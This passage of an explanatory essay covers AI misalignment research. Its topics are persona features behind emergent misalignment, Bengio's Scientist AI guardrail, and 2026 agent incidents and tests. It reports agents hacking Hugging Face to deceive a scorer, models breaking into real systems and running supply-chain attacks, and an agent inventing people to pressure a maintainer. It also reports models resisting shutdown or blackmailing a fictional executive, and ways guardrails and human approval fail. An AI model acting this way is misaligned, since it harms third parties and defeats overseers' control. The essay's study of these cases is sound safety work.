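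Later studies looked for the cause inside the models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) examined four models for features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable themes. Training on harmful examples strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those related to safety and to being an assistant. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model made up to 62% of its answers misaligned, while adjusting single features in misaligned models brought their behaviour nearly back to normal. A search of a million web documents linked the features to stories about villains and domination, but text on these themes was not enough by itself to cause misalignment. The effect also depended on how the training responses were structured or worded.

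*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified persona-related patterns before any harmful training, so these patterns are more likely to contribute to the misbehaviour than merely to describe it afterwards. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers another explanation, that harmful training damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. It proposes repeating the training while preserving that ability and checking whether the assistant still shifts towards harmful characters.

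These results are evidence against the idea that a system is safe as long as nobody trains it to pursue outcomes. They are weaker evidence that predictors acquire goals. A model that writes about enslaving humanity is not necessarily trying to do it. It might write the same thing whatever effect its words had, and it would then fail Kenton and colleagues' test of agency. GPT-4o was also not a pure predictor, because OpenAI had already used human ratings to turn it into an assistant. But if developers gave such a model tools and let it act on what it writes, it could harm its users whether or not it had a goal of its own.

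### The Scientist AI

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) suspect that implicit agency is the root cause of misalignment. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, they propose a system called the Scientist AI, which should block both routes to unwanted goals. It has a predictor at its centre and leaves any action to separate software. Most of the team works at LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025.

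The first step is to rewrite the training data as statements that are definitely true or false. Measurements, proven theorems and the outputs of computations count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record that somebody said something. In the paper's example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards becomes the statement that the society made this claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. Similarly, if a writer says he wants power, the predictor has to explain why he wrote that, and doesn't learn to write it too.

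The second step is to train the predictor to approximate a Bayesian posterior. This is the probability that each statement is true, calculated by starting with broad initial beliefs that favour simple explanations and updating them on all the records. For example, suppose a drug has a 20% chance of working, and the chance that a paper claims it works is 80% if it does and 30% if it doesn't. One claim raises the probability that the drug works to 40%, and a second, independent claim raises it to 64%. A program that imitated the two papers would just repeat that the drug works. To make the predictor estimate whether the drug works as well as what papers claim, training must include "the drug works" among the possible explanations of each paper. A component called the Explainer proposes further explanations, and the predictor estimates how likely they are.

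The third step, consequence-invariant training, removes any reward for influencing the world. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and developers may not choose between versions based on what happened after release. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results and the outer loops that Krueger and colleagues tested. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. Developers may record those effects later, but may use them only as ordinary training data for a future predictor.

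Bengio and colleagues also define this property mathematically, as a symmetry. Their example is a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line. If the predictor publishes a probability between 25% and 75% that the marker will move right, that becomes the true probability. Every forecast in this range is accurate, so the predictor could steer the marker by choosing which forecast to publish. To bring the marker to +5, it could forecast a 70% chance of moving right whenever the marker is below 5 and 30% whenever it is above.

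Left and right are interchangeable in this world, so a consequence-invariant predictor that forecasts 70% at −3 must forecast 30% at +3. A predictor steering towards +5 would break this rule by forecasting 70% at both positions. But one steering towards 0 would satisfy it, because its forecasts would be 70% at −3 and 30% at +3. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues have not analysed.

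In the fourth step, ordinary code called the scaffold determines how the predictions are used. It can use tools or carry out a task that people assign, but its rules for choosing between outputs must be explicit and open to audit.

The final step is a guardrail, which uses the predictor to check each output before release. It compares the log-odds of a harmful event, ln(p/(1 − p)), with and without the output, and withholds the output if the increase reaches a threshold. If the output would raise the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, the log-odds rise by about 0.7, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would block it. It would also block an output that raises the probability from one in a million to two in a million, because the log-odds rise by almost the same amount. The comparison assumes that withholding the output is safe, which is not always true in an emergency.

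### A bound on dangerous predictors

Training could produce a dangerous predictor by chance even if nothing in it rewards harm. Bengio and colleagues' main theorem limits how likely this is. They start from a particular harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor is dangerous if releasing its answers, with the guardrail in place, raises the log-odds of that event by more than a chosen limit compared with releasing nothing. They then sort all possible predictors into bands, so that those in the same band have roughly the same training error. At every stage of training,

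probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share in a band. Suppose that at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band before training, and that training multiplies this share by at most 1,000. Then at most one in a million in each band is dangerous after training. The overall probability is an average across the bands, so it can't exceed one in a million either.

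The proof is simple because the theorem assumes that C_bad has a limit. The bound is useful only if the product is small, and in practice nobody can compute either factor directly. Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail would have to approve 100 harmful messages to each of 100 users of a mental-health chatbot. If 1% of predictors make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

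They describe this number as illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. If a single flaw caused all 10,000 errors, the share would be 1%. With C_bad at 1,000, the bound would then be 10, which does not restrict a probability. Vetter and colleagues' result suggests this is a real concern, since changing one feature altered a large share of a model's answers. The models they studied had learned to imitate text, and the Scientist AI might not develop such features. But Bengio and colleagues accept that dangerous predictors may be much less rare if harmful errors barely affect the training error.

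They expect C_bad to be small because training contains no signal that points towards harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only through accidental correlations. They suggest checking whether the information available to the training algorithm can distinguish dangerous predictors from others with similar error. Researchers could also search a band for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it.

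### Inner goals, self-fulfilling forecasts and unspoken knowledge

One objection is that training might produce a network containing an inner optimiser, its own search for ways to achieve some goal, even though the training objective rewards only accuracy. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network could do serious harm only by repeatedly giving the guardrail risk estimates that are too low. That would make it one of the rare dangerous predictors their theorem already covers, whatever caused its errors.

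This reply depends on coordinated errors being rare, but an inner optimiser could coordinate them. "Understate the risk whenever it helps the goal" is a short rule that could produce thousands of matching errors. Goldblum and colleagues found that neural networks favour simple patterns, so treating the errors as independent may greatly underestimate how often they occur together. Bengio and colleagues require training to include a substantial share of questions about harm, which would penalise a network that always understated the risk, but the penalty would be much smaller for a network that did so only in rare situations.

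Self-fulfilling forecasts raise another difficulty, since the predictor might have to choose between several consistent answers. Bengio and colleagues avoid this by treating publication as an intervention, an outside change to the world whose effects the predictor estimates. It can work out what would happen to the bank if someone published 5%, or if someone published 99%, and each question has one answer. The scaffold then chooses which forecast to release under its audited rules, for example by preferring the one that leads to less harm. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), which studies forecasts with several consistent answers, agrees that in this design the choice arises in the scaffold, not the predictor. People still have to decide which outcomes the scaffold should prefer, which brings back the difficulty of writing a good objective.

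A third worry is that a network might contain information that its answers don't reveal, a problem Paul Christiano and colleagues called eliciting latent knowledge. The predictor might also learn to treat "the drug works" as meaning "experts would say the drug works", because most of its data are records of what people said. Bengio and colleagues argue that the literal meaning should fit the data better, because one fact about a drug can explain papers, measurements and patients' reports together. The Explainer also has to put its reasons into words, and these reasons affect the final probability, so a false rationale should reduce accuracy. But experts are usually right, so the two interpretations will agree on most of the data. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network could contain information it cannot express in words, and that they have only partly solved the problem.

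### What the argument leaves open

Bengio and colleagues specify what the software that rewrites the training data must achieve, but they give no algorithm for it. The software would have to process an enormous amount of text and could make mistakes. Developers would also have to train a capable predictor from scratch, because the proposed one doesn't start from an existing language model. When LawZero (2026) announced the work, it called it a formal case that rests on assumptions, and it proposed experiments to test those assumptions. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.

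The safety argument excludes honest mistakes, which are the failures the learning view predicts. It measures harm by the posterior's estimate, which can be wrong if the data don't reveal a hazard. If no record shows that two drugs are deadly together, an ideal predictor may approve the combination and still not count as dangerous by this measure. The Scientist AI could therefore have no hidden goals and still fail in unfamiliar conditions.

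The argument also assumes that individually acceptable outputs don't add up to serious harm. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would release 20 outputs that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.1. If their effects add up, a 1% chance of harm becomes about 7%. Bengio and colleagues say developers must check or assume that this doesn't happen in a particular deployment, and suggest giving the system one limited risk budget for all its outputs.

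The argument does not cover deliberate misuse or agents that developers build on top of the predictor. The second exclusion matters because LawZero plans to have the predictor supervise agents. An agent could keep rewording a harmful action until the predictor, acting as a guardrail, mistakenly allows it. Over many attempts, even a very low error rate could let one version through. This can happen even if the predictor has no goals, because the agent's search finds the predictor's errors. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends combining the Scientist AI with independent checks and operational controls, so that a harmful action has to get past more than one safeguard.

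## What the agent incidents and tests of 2025 and 2026 show

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into the computer systems of real organisations while their developers were testing them. On the design view, the likely causes are how freely the agents could act and what they were scored on. On the learning view, the agents met situations their training had not prepared them for. The testers also made ordinary mistakes, such as leaving an internet connection open, which could explain an incident without supporting either view. Most of the incidents had several of these causes, so we learn more from comparisons where most conditions stayed the same.

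### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. In each task of the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known vulnerability and must exploit it to obtain a secret string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. It meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet.

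METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face and obtained private database records and code.

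The agents apparently attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer is the software that decides whether an agent has passed. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs unintentionally cannot be exploited through the specified vulnerability, so an agent given one of these tasks could pass only by cheating. The agents worked out the flags within hours, but they assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. They spent days looking for ways to deceive this check, and attacked Hugging Face in search of clues about it. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have scored perfectly by submitting the flags.

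This is reward hacking, with the flag as the proxy objective. It is also good evidence of goal-directed behaviour, because the agents changed their plans to suit what they believed about the scorer. A model that cheated out of habit would have submitted the flag as soon as it had one. The agents' behaviour comes close to passing the test for agency that Kenton and colleagues proposed. The instructions may have encouraged the agents to consider the scorer by stating that any other way of getting the flag would count as a failure. Earlier training may also have taught the models to pursue high scores.

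The impossible tasks explain why the agents looked for a way to cheat, but not why they attacked another company, since they could have reported that the tasks were impossible. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part, although their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. One researcher noted that OpenAI had in some cases trained agents to collaborate with other agents, which could explain why these agents followed requests from the board.

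The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. Shortly before agreeing that scope with OpenAI, METR had called for independent inquiries into such causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions METR wanted answered, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. These shares don't show that the research model was more inclined to attack, because most of the agents in the test may also have been copies of it.

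OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face incident on both the models and the conditions they ran under. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company wrote that the models had operated "under reduced safeguards" and had acted against the goals of their assigned tasks. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported that OpenAI had traced the behaviour back to May and considered it a failure of alignment as much as of security. The plan of action in OpenAI's technical report covers network protections and monitoring, as well as changes to how the company trains its models. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

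Autonomy made the attack larger. Hundreds of agents worked for days without anyone approving their steps, and Wijk and colleagues believe the agents together achieved things that no single agent could have. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. But the agents began trying to cheat before they found each other, so their collaboration cannot explain why they started.

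These findings are less certain than their precision suggests. The three investigators had six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. They found that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about.

### Real targets in a supposed simulation

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, belonging to three organisations in all. Each model's task was to find a flag by breaking into a fictional company's network. The models were told the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between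 Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environments, had left access open.

The test's set-up is enough to explain how these incidents began. A hand-written program with the same orders and open connection could also have attacked the wrong company. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. But the three models involved behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real.

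Claude Opus 4.7 was responsible for four of the six runs. In all four, it eventually recognised that the system it was attacking was real, but this never caused it to stop. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. Claude Mythos 5, a newer model, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, it had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

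Mythos 5's inference from the date looks like a mistake caused by distributional shift. People use a model after its training data end, so the model can mistake the present for an invented future. Opus 4.7's conduct is harder to explain this way, because the model continued after correctly identifying the system as real. In two runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

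Anthropic found it encouraging that the newest model stopped, but warned against drawing conclusions from three different scenarios. We also can't infer much about the models' inclinations from the rate of six in 141,006 runs (about one in 23,500), because Anthropic counted every run in which a model could have obtained internet access. Models that reach a real system could attack it at a much higher rate.

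### Different models on the same task

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in the same month. It ran seven models on two simulated networks, deliberately gave them internet access, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous activity. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The counts for each model can be worked out from the report's totals.

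| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Mythos 5** | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| **Five other models** | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 21% of its runs and Sol in 3%. Both had internet access and no classifiers, so autonomy alone cannot explain the difference. It probably comes partly from the models, either because their developers trained them differently or because one was better at finding ways to attack. Chance is a less likely explanation, because a difference this large would occur only about once in 50 times if the runs were independent and the two models were equally prone to such actions.

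However, the runs were not independent. A single agent took most of the actions in a sustained attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents in other runs later found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so misbehaviour in one run made misbehaviour in later runs more likely.

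AISI's explanation includes almost every cause in dispute. The agents pursued their goal persistently, had open internet access, and worked without monitoring designed for the test. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack but did not say how they were allowed to use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI notes that the faulty prompt does not fully explain what happened, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

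AISI then built a simulation based on the summer's incidents and used it to test GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model. It counted supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people install. Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5, an older model, completed none, though AISI gave it fewer tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

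These percentages may come from small samples. If Astra and Sol had the same number of runs, each had at least 48, which would mean 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. Even with only 48 runs each, a difference this large would occur by chance only about six times in 1,000 if the models' true rates were equal, so it is probably real.

The difference could still be one of skill, because completing an attack takes both willingness and ability. Suppose Astra and Sol each attempted an attack in 30% of runs, but Astra succeeded in 97% of its attempts and Sol in 21%. Astra would then complete an attack in about 29% of runs and Sol in about 6%, even though they were equally willing.

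A later test suggests that Astra is much more skilled than Sol. In December 2026 AISI published results from tests in which models had permission to attack Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while Sol never succeeded. Because of a configuration error, the models started further inside the network than AISI intended, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that no security team was defending it.

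Skill is probably not the whole explanation, however. In the September simulation, Astra also had a higher overall rate of unsanctioned activities, including inventing identities and posting comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. These take less skill than breaking into a well-defended network. The results are consistent with Bengio's hypothesis that models which are better at finding ways to reach a goal will misbehave more, but other effects of training could also explain them.

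### When a developer's tests point the other way

OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which OpenAI published with the model, reports that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's coding tool Codex, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

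Both sets of results could be right. OpenAI had changed Astra's training to improve its alignment, and a model can improve in the kinds of cases its developers thought of but not in others. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face incident, suspected this had happened when he saw several kinds of misbehaviour drop to almost zero. Transformer, an AI news site, quotes his view that this looks like "papering over specific problems" while leaving the underlying drives in place. The post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* adds that less serious flags were almost as common for Astra as for Sol.

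If Greenblatt is right, the learning view explains Astra's behaviour well, because what Astra learned in training did not carry over to a new kind of case. But the evidence is indirect. The Codex tasks and AISI's simulation differed in difficulty, instructions and opportunities for attack, any of which could have reversed the order. OpenAI revised the system card six days after publishing it to add that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. According to Eastern Eye, OpenAI scrapped the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and paused training of its most capable models after tests in which GPT-6.1 fell short on staying within scope and reporting its own work accurately.

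What readers learn also depends on what developers choose to emphasise. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI's launch announcement omitted AISI's findings, although the system card described them.

### Changing the instructions

In some tests, rewording a model's instructions had a large effect on its misbehaviour, though it should make little difference if the misbehaviour comes from a fixed goal. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* gives a rate of up to 12% for out-of-scope attacks in AISI tests where it was unclear whether Astra was allowed to use the internet. MindStudio, which sells tools for building agents, reports unauthorised actions in 60 of 499 runs (also 12%) under one configuration and in 2 of 500 under another. If the two configurations differed mainly in how clearly the prompt set the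 scope, clearer wording reduced the rate by a factor of about 30. If OpenAI also changed the model between them, training caused part of the reduction.

Clearer wording did not stop every attack. Help Net Security reports that when AISI changed the prompt to limit Astra to a list of local systems, the model still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet.

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI agents, had found a similar pattern in 2025 when they tested whether models would let a person switch them off. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, a model works through a series of simple maths problems and learns partway through that the computer will shut down before the work is done. In an early version of the experiment, OpenAI's model o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs.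 When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, that number fell to 7.

The full study covered 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Some models rarely or never resisted, while the highest rate of resistance was 97%, even with explicit instructions not to interfere. The rates also depended on how clear and emphatic the instruction was. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put a model's standing instructions, than in the user's message.

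Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that the models resisted shutdown because they were confused about which instruction took priority, not because they wanted to survive. When they stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 stopped resisting. This explanation fits the large effect of wording, but it is less reassuring about training, which had taught the models to treat an unfinished maths exercise as a reason to override a shutdown instruction.

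These experiments suggest that training affects behaviour, since models differed under the same wording, and that the objective people set also matters, since changing the wording changed what the same model did. People can therefore prevent much of the misbehaviour by writing better instructions, but only if they foresee what the instructions need to cover. In July, AISI did not forbid deceiving strangers on the internet because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. The designer of the cleaning robot had the same difficulty listing everything it should not break.

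### The same model with more or less freedom

Measuring the effect of autonomy would require giving one model the same tasks with different amounts of freedom and counting its mistakes at each level. No published study of such attacks appears to have done this. The comparisons between models kept autonomy roughly constant, so they show that something else matters but don't rule out an effect of autonomy.

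In AISI's September simulation, Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person who read and refused these requests might have prevented some of the attacks. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so a person waiting to answer requests could not have stopped them. Whether a model asks depends on its training, so the same amount of human supervision can protect people from one model and not from another. To avoid relying on the model to ask, developers would have to block risky actions until a person approved them.

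Other safeguards reduce the harm without changing what the model tries to do. The maintainer's refusal kept malicious code out of the open-source project, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its security alert. Anthropic says the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents. In these cases autonomy mainly amplified the harm, since each safeguard applied only after the model had chosen a harmful action.

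### From test ranges to ordinary use

These results cannot be used to estimate how often similar incidents happen in ordinary use. In all the incidents described here, the testers had switched off or reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and had given them tasks that involved attacking computers. A model told to break into one system is much more likely to break into another than a model writing a sales report is. AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

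Models may also behave differently if they suspect a test, and it is hard to say whether they will behave better or worse. Mythos 5 went ahead with its attack because it concluded that nothing was real. In a 2025 experiment that Aengus Lynch and colleagues ran with Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 had the chance to blackmail a fictional executive who was about to replace it. It did so in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was being tested. A simulation could therefore overstate the danger from one model and understate it for another.

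No one has published how many tasks deployed agents have carried out, so the rate of known incidents can't be calculated. In September 2026, according to Help Net Security, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files. One such break-in per thousand comparable tasks would be alarming, but one per billion would mean that these agents break the law less often than most people do. The number of known incidents is probably also too low. Anthropic found its three breaches only because it reviewed old records, and the two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

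## Whether developers can choose less autonomy, and at what cost

Any developer could have responded to the break-ins of 2026 by giving its agents less freedom. Some writers think that competition makes this unrealistic, and that the problems are therefore certain to occur even though developers could in principle avoid them. The best-known case for this view is Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which replies to Karnofsky's proposal that AI systems should advise people and leave the action to them.

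### Speed and learning

Gwern's first argument is economic. When engineers speed up one step of a process, the remaining steps take up a growing share of the time and limit further gains, a constraint known as Amdahl's law. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the rest of the process can never make those decisions more than twice as fast.

The incentive to remove human approval grows as models get faster, even if the approvals take no longer than before. Suppose a coding agent works on a task for nine minutes and its user spends one minute approving its commands. Dropping the approvals saves a tenth of the time. If a new model does the agent's part ten times as fast, the task takes 1.9 minutes with approvals and 0.9 without, so a firm that drops them works more than twice as fast as one that keeps them.

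A person can also make the results worse. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which players consult chess programs during a game. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, players were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

His second argument is that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a material fails. If it learns from tests at random temperatures, it needs on the order of 1,000 tests to locate the threshold to within a degree. If it can choose each test to halve the remaining range, it needs only ten, because 2^10 is 1,024. Similarly, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, but became superhuman only by playing against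 itself and exploring positions that no human game contained.

The second argument is a weaker case against advisory systems. A program that chooses its own experiments or training examples controls some of its learning, but it doesn't need permission to send e-mail or change a company's database. AlphaGo's practice games affected nothing outside the computer. Language models acquire much of their general knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text, before any reinforcement learning. The pressure to let systems act without approval therefore comes mainly from speed and convenience.

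Gwern accepted that laws or the fear of rare disasters might slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expected the pressure to adopt them to remain. Drexler expected specialised services to win commercially despite the advantages of agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, goes further than Gwern, claiming that engineers can't get a docile tool just by wanting one, because training a model to be effective also makes it more driven. But it adds that companies are also choosing to pursue agents, because users want them and they make business sense.

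### Reasons to build systems with goals

After rejecting the mathematical argument that intelligence implies goals, Rohin Shah considered other reasons why people might build goal-directed systems. The most obvious is that people have goals and want help achieving them. Shah replied that only the combined system of person and machine has to pursue the goal. For example, someone could decide each morning what the machine should do, and the machine could plan no further than that day. He argued that people could get much of the benefit this way without giving the machine a long-term goal. He didn't claim that this would be safe, since very powerful planning over a single day could still do great harm.

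He gave more weight to the argument that searching for ways to reach a goal can find solutions no person would have thought of, such as AlphaGo's famous move against Lee Sedol. He still thought alternatives were worth looking for. A system might imitate human reasoning but continue it for much longer than a person could, or remain unsure of the goal and ask whenever its options differed greatly.

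Two other reasons seemed weak to Shah. One is that humans and other animals are intelligent and have goals, but evolution produced all of them by blind search, so they are poor evidence about machines that people build in another way. The other is that a goal makes a machine predictable, just as we can predict that Magnus Carlsen will beat an amateur at chess without knowing which moves he will play. Shah answered that if the goal is harmful, this only lets us predict the catastrophe.

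The remaining reason was that reinforcement learning looked like the most likely route to very capable AI. Shah doubted at the time that it would produce long-term planners, because a program learning by trial and error to run a company would have to go through the whole job many times. This doubt has weakened as developers have built agents that work on a task for days.

### Five settings for one coding assistant

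Feng and colleagues argue that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They illustrate this by describing one agent, which researches an economic question, at five levels of autonomy named after the user's role. The table applies their levels to a coding assistant whose user wants to fix a shop's broken login page.

| User's role | What the assistant does | What the user does |
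|---|---|---|
| **Operator** | Suggests code when asked | Plans the repair and directs each step |
| **Collaborator** | Drafts a plan and carries out some of it | Edits the plan, does the rest, and can take over at any point |
| **Consultant** | Plans and does most of the work, and asks for advice | Gives preferences and requests changes |
| **Approver** | Works alone until it is stuck or reaches a risky step, such as changing the live customer database | Supplies passwords and approves or refuses |
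| **Observer** | Works round every obstacle until the page is repaired | Reads the log and can shut everything off |

Mitchell and colleagues oppose fully autonomous agents and would have developers stop short of the last row. Nothing about the model forces a developer to go that far, and usage data suggest that autonomy does not depend on capability alone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth. If it depended only on capability, sudden jumps with each new model would be more likely.

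Developers can choose a lower level of autonomy, but doing so has drawbacks. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a person may introduce errors when the material is too complex for people to understand, as happened in advanced chess. They also point out that a level can give false reassurance. If an agent can't make money alone but can once its user clicks "approve", it is about as risky as one that needs no approval. The fourth level, at which the user approves the agent's actions, therefore protects people only if the user reads the requests.

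### What human approval catches

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked for the user's permission before running a command or editing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so this rate doesn't by itself show that users were careless. To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic altered one request to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

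Anthropic also gave the commands to a classifier, a separate program that judges each action before the agent takes it. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers stopped only six that it would have let through, so requiring both checks would have blocked 943, or just under 90%.

These figures make step-by-step approval look much weaker than in the earlier example of a 100-step task, where the reviewer caught 90% of the errors. If she caught only 13.6%, the chance that at least one error got through would fall from 63% to about 58%, instead of to just under 10%.

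Anthropic sells the product and published these results to justify a change to it. The testers may also have been less careful than usual, because mistakes in the test environment could not damage their own projects. Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. A model graded the harm, and because users chose their own mode, differences between the users or their tasks could explain part of the gap.

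Long before coding agents existed, psychologists found a similar weakness called automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a blog post, describes a flight-simulation experiment that Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 1999. When the aid failed to flag a problem, people using it missed the problem 41% of the time, compared with 3% for people working without an aid.

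People may also become less careful when they review finished work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that normally takes effect only after someone accepts it. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote about 22% fewer comments on specific lines in their latest reviews than in their earliest.

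Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code, so the rise in approvals may have been a reasonable response to better code. They found that approval of human programmers' pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. Reviews also came later, after a median of 13.5 hours instead of 3.9, probably more because of a growing backlog than slower reading. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports a similar rise in approval, but it analyses the same data set, so it isn't independent confirmation.

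### Asking less often

Many users choose not to approve each action an agent takes. In data Anthropic published in February 2026, new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. By June, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that approved some commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

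The experienced users still supervised the agent, but they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. They interrupted it in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. People also pay more attention to some requests than to others. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them for a whole task, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action. A plan lets the user notice that the agent has misunderstood the task, which is hard to see from one command.

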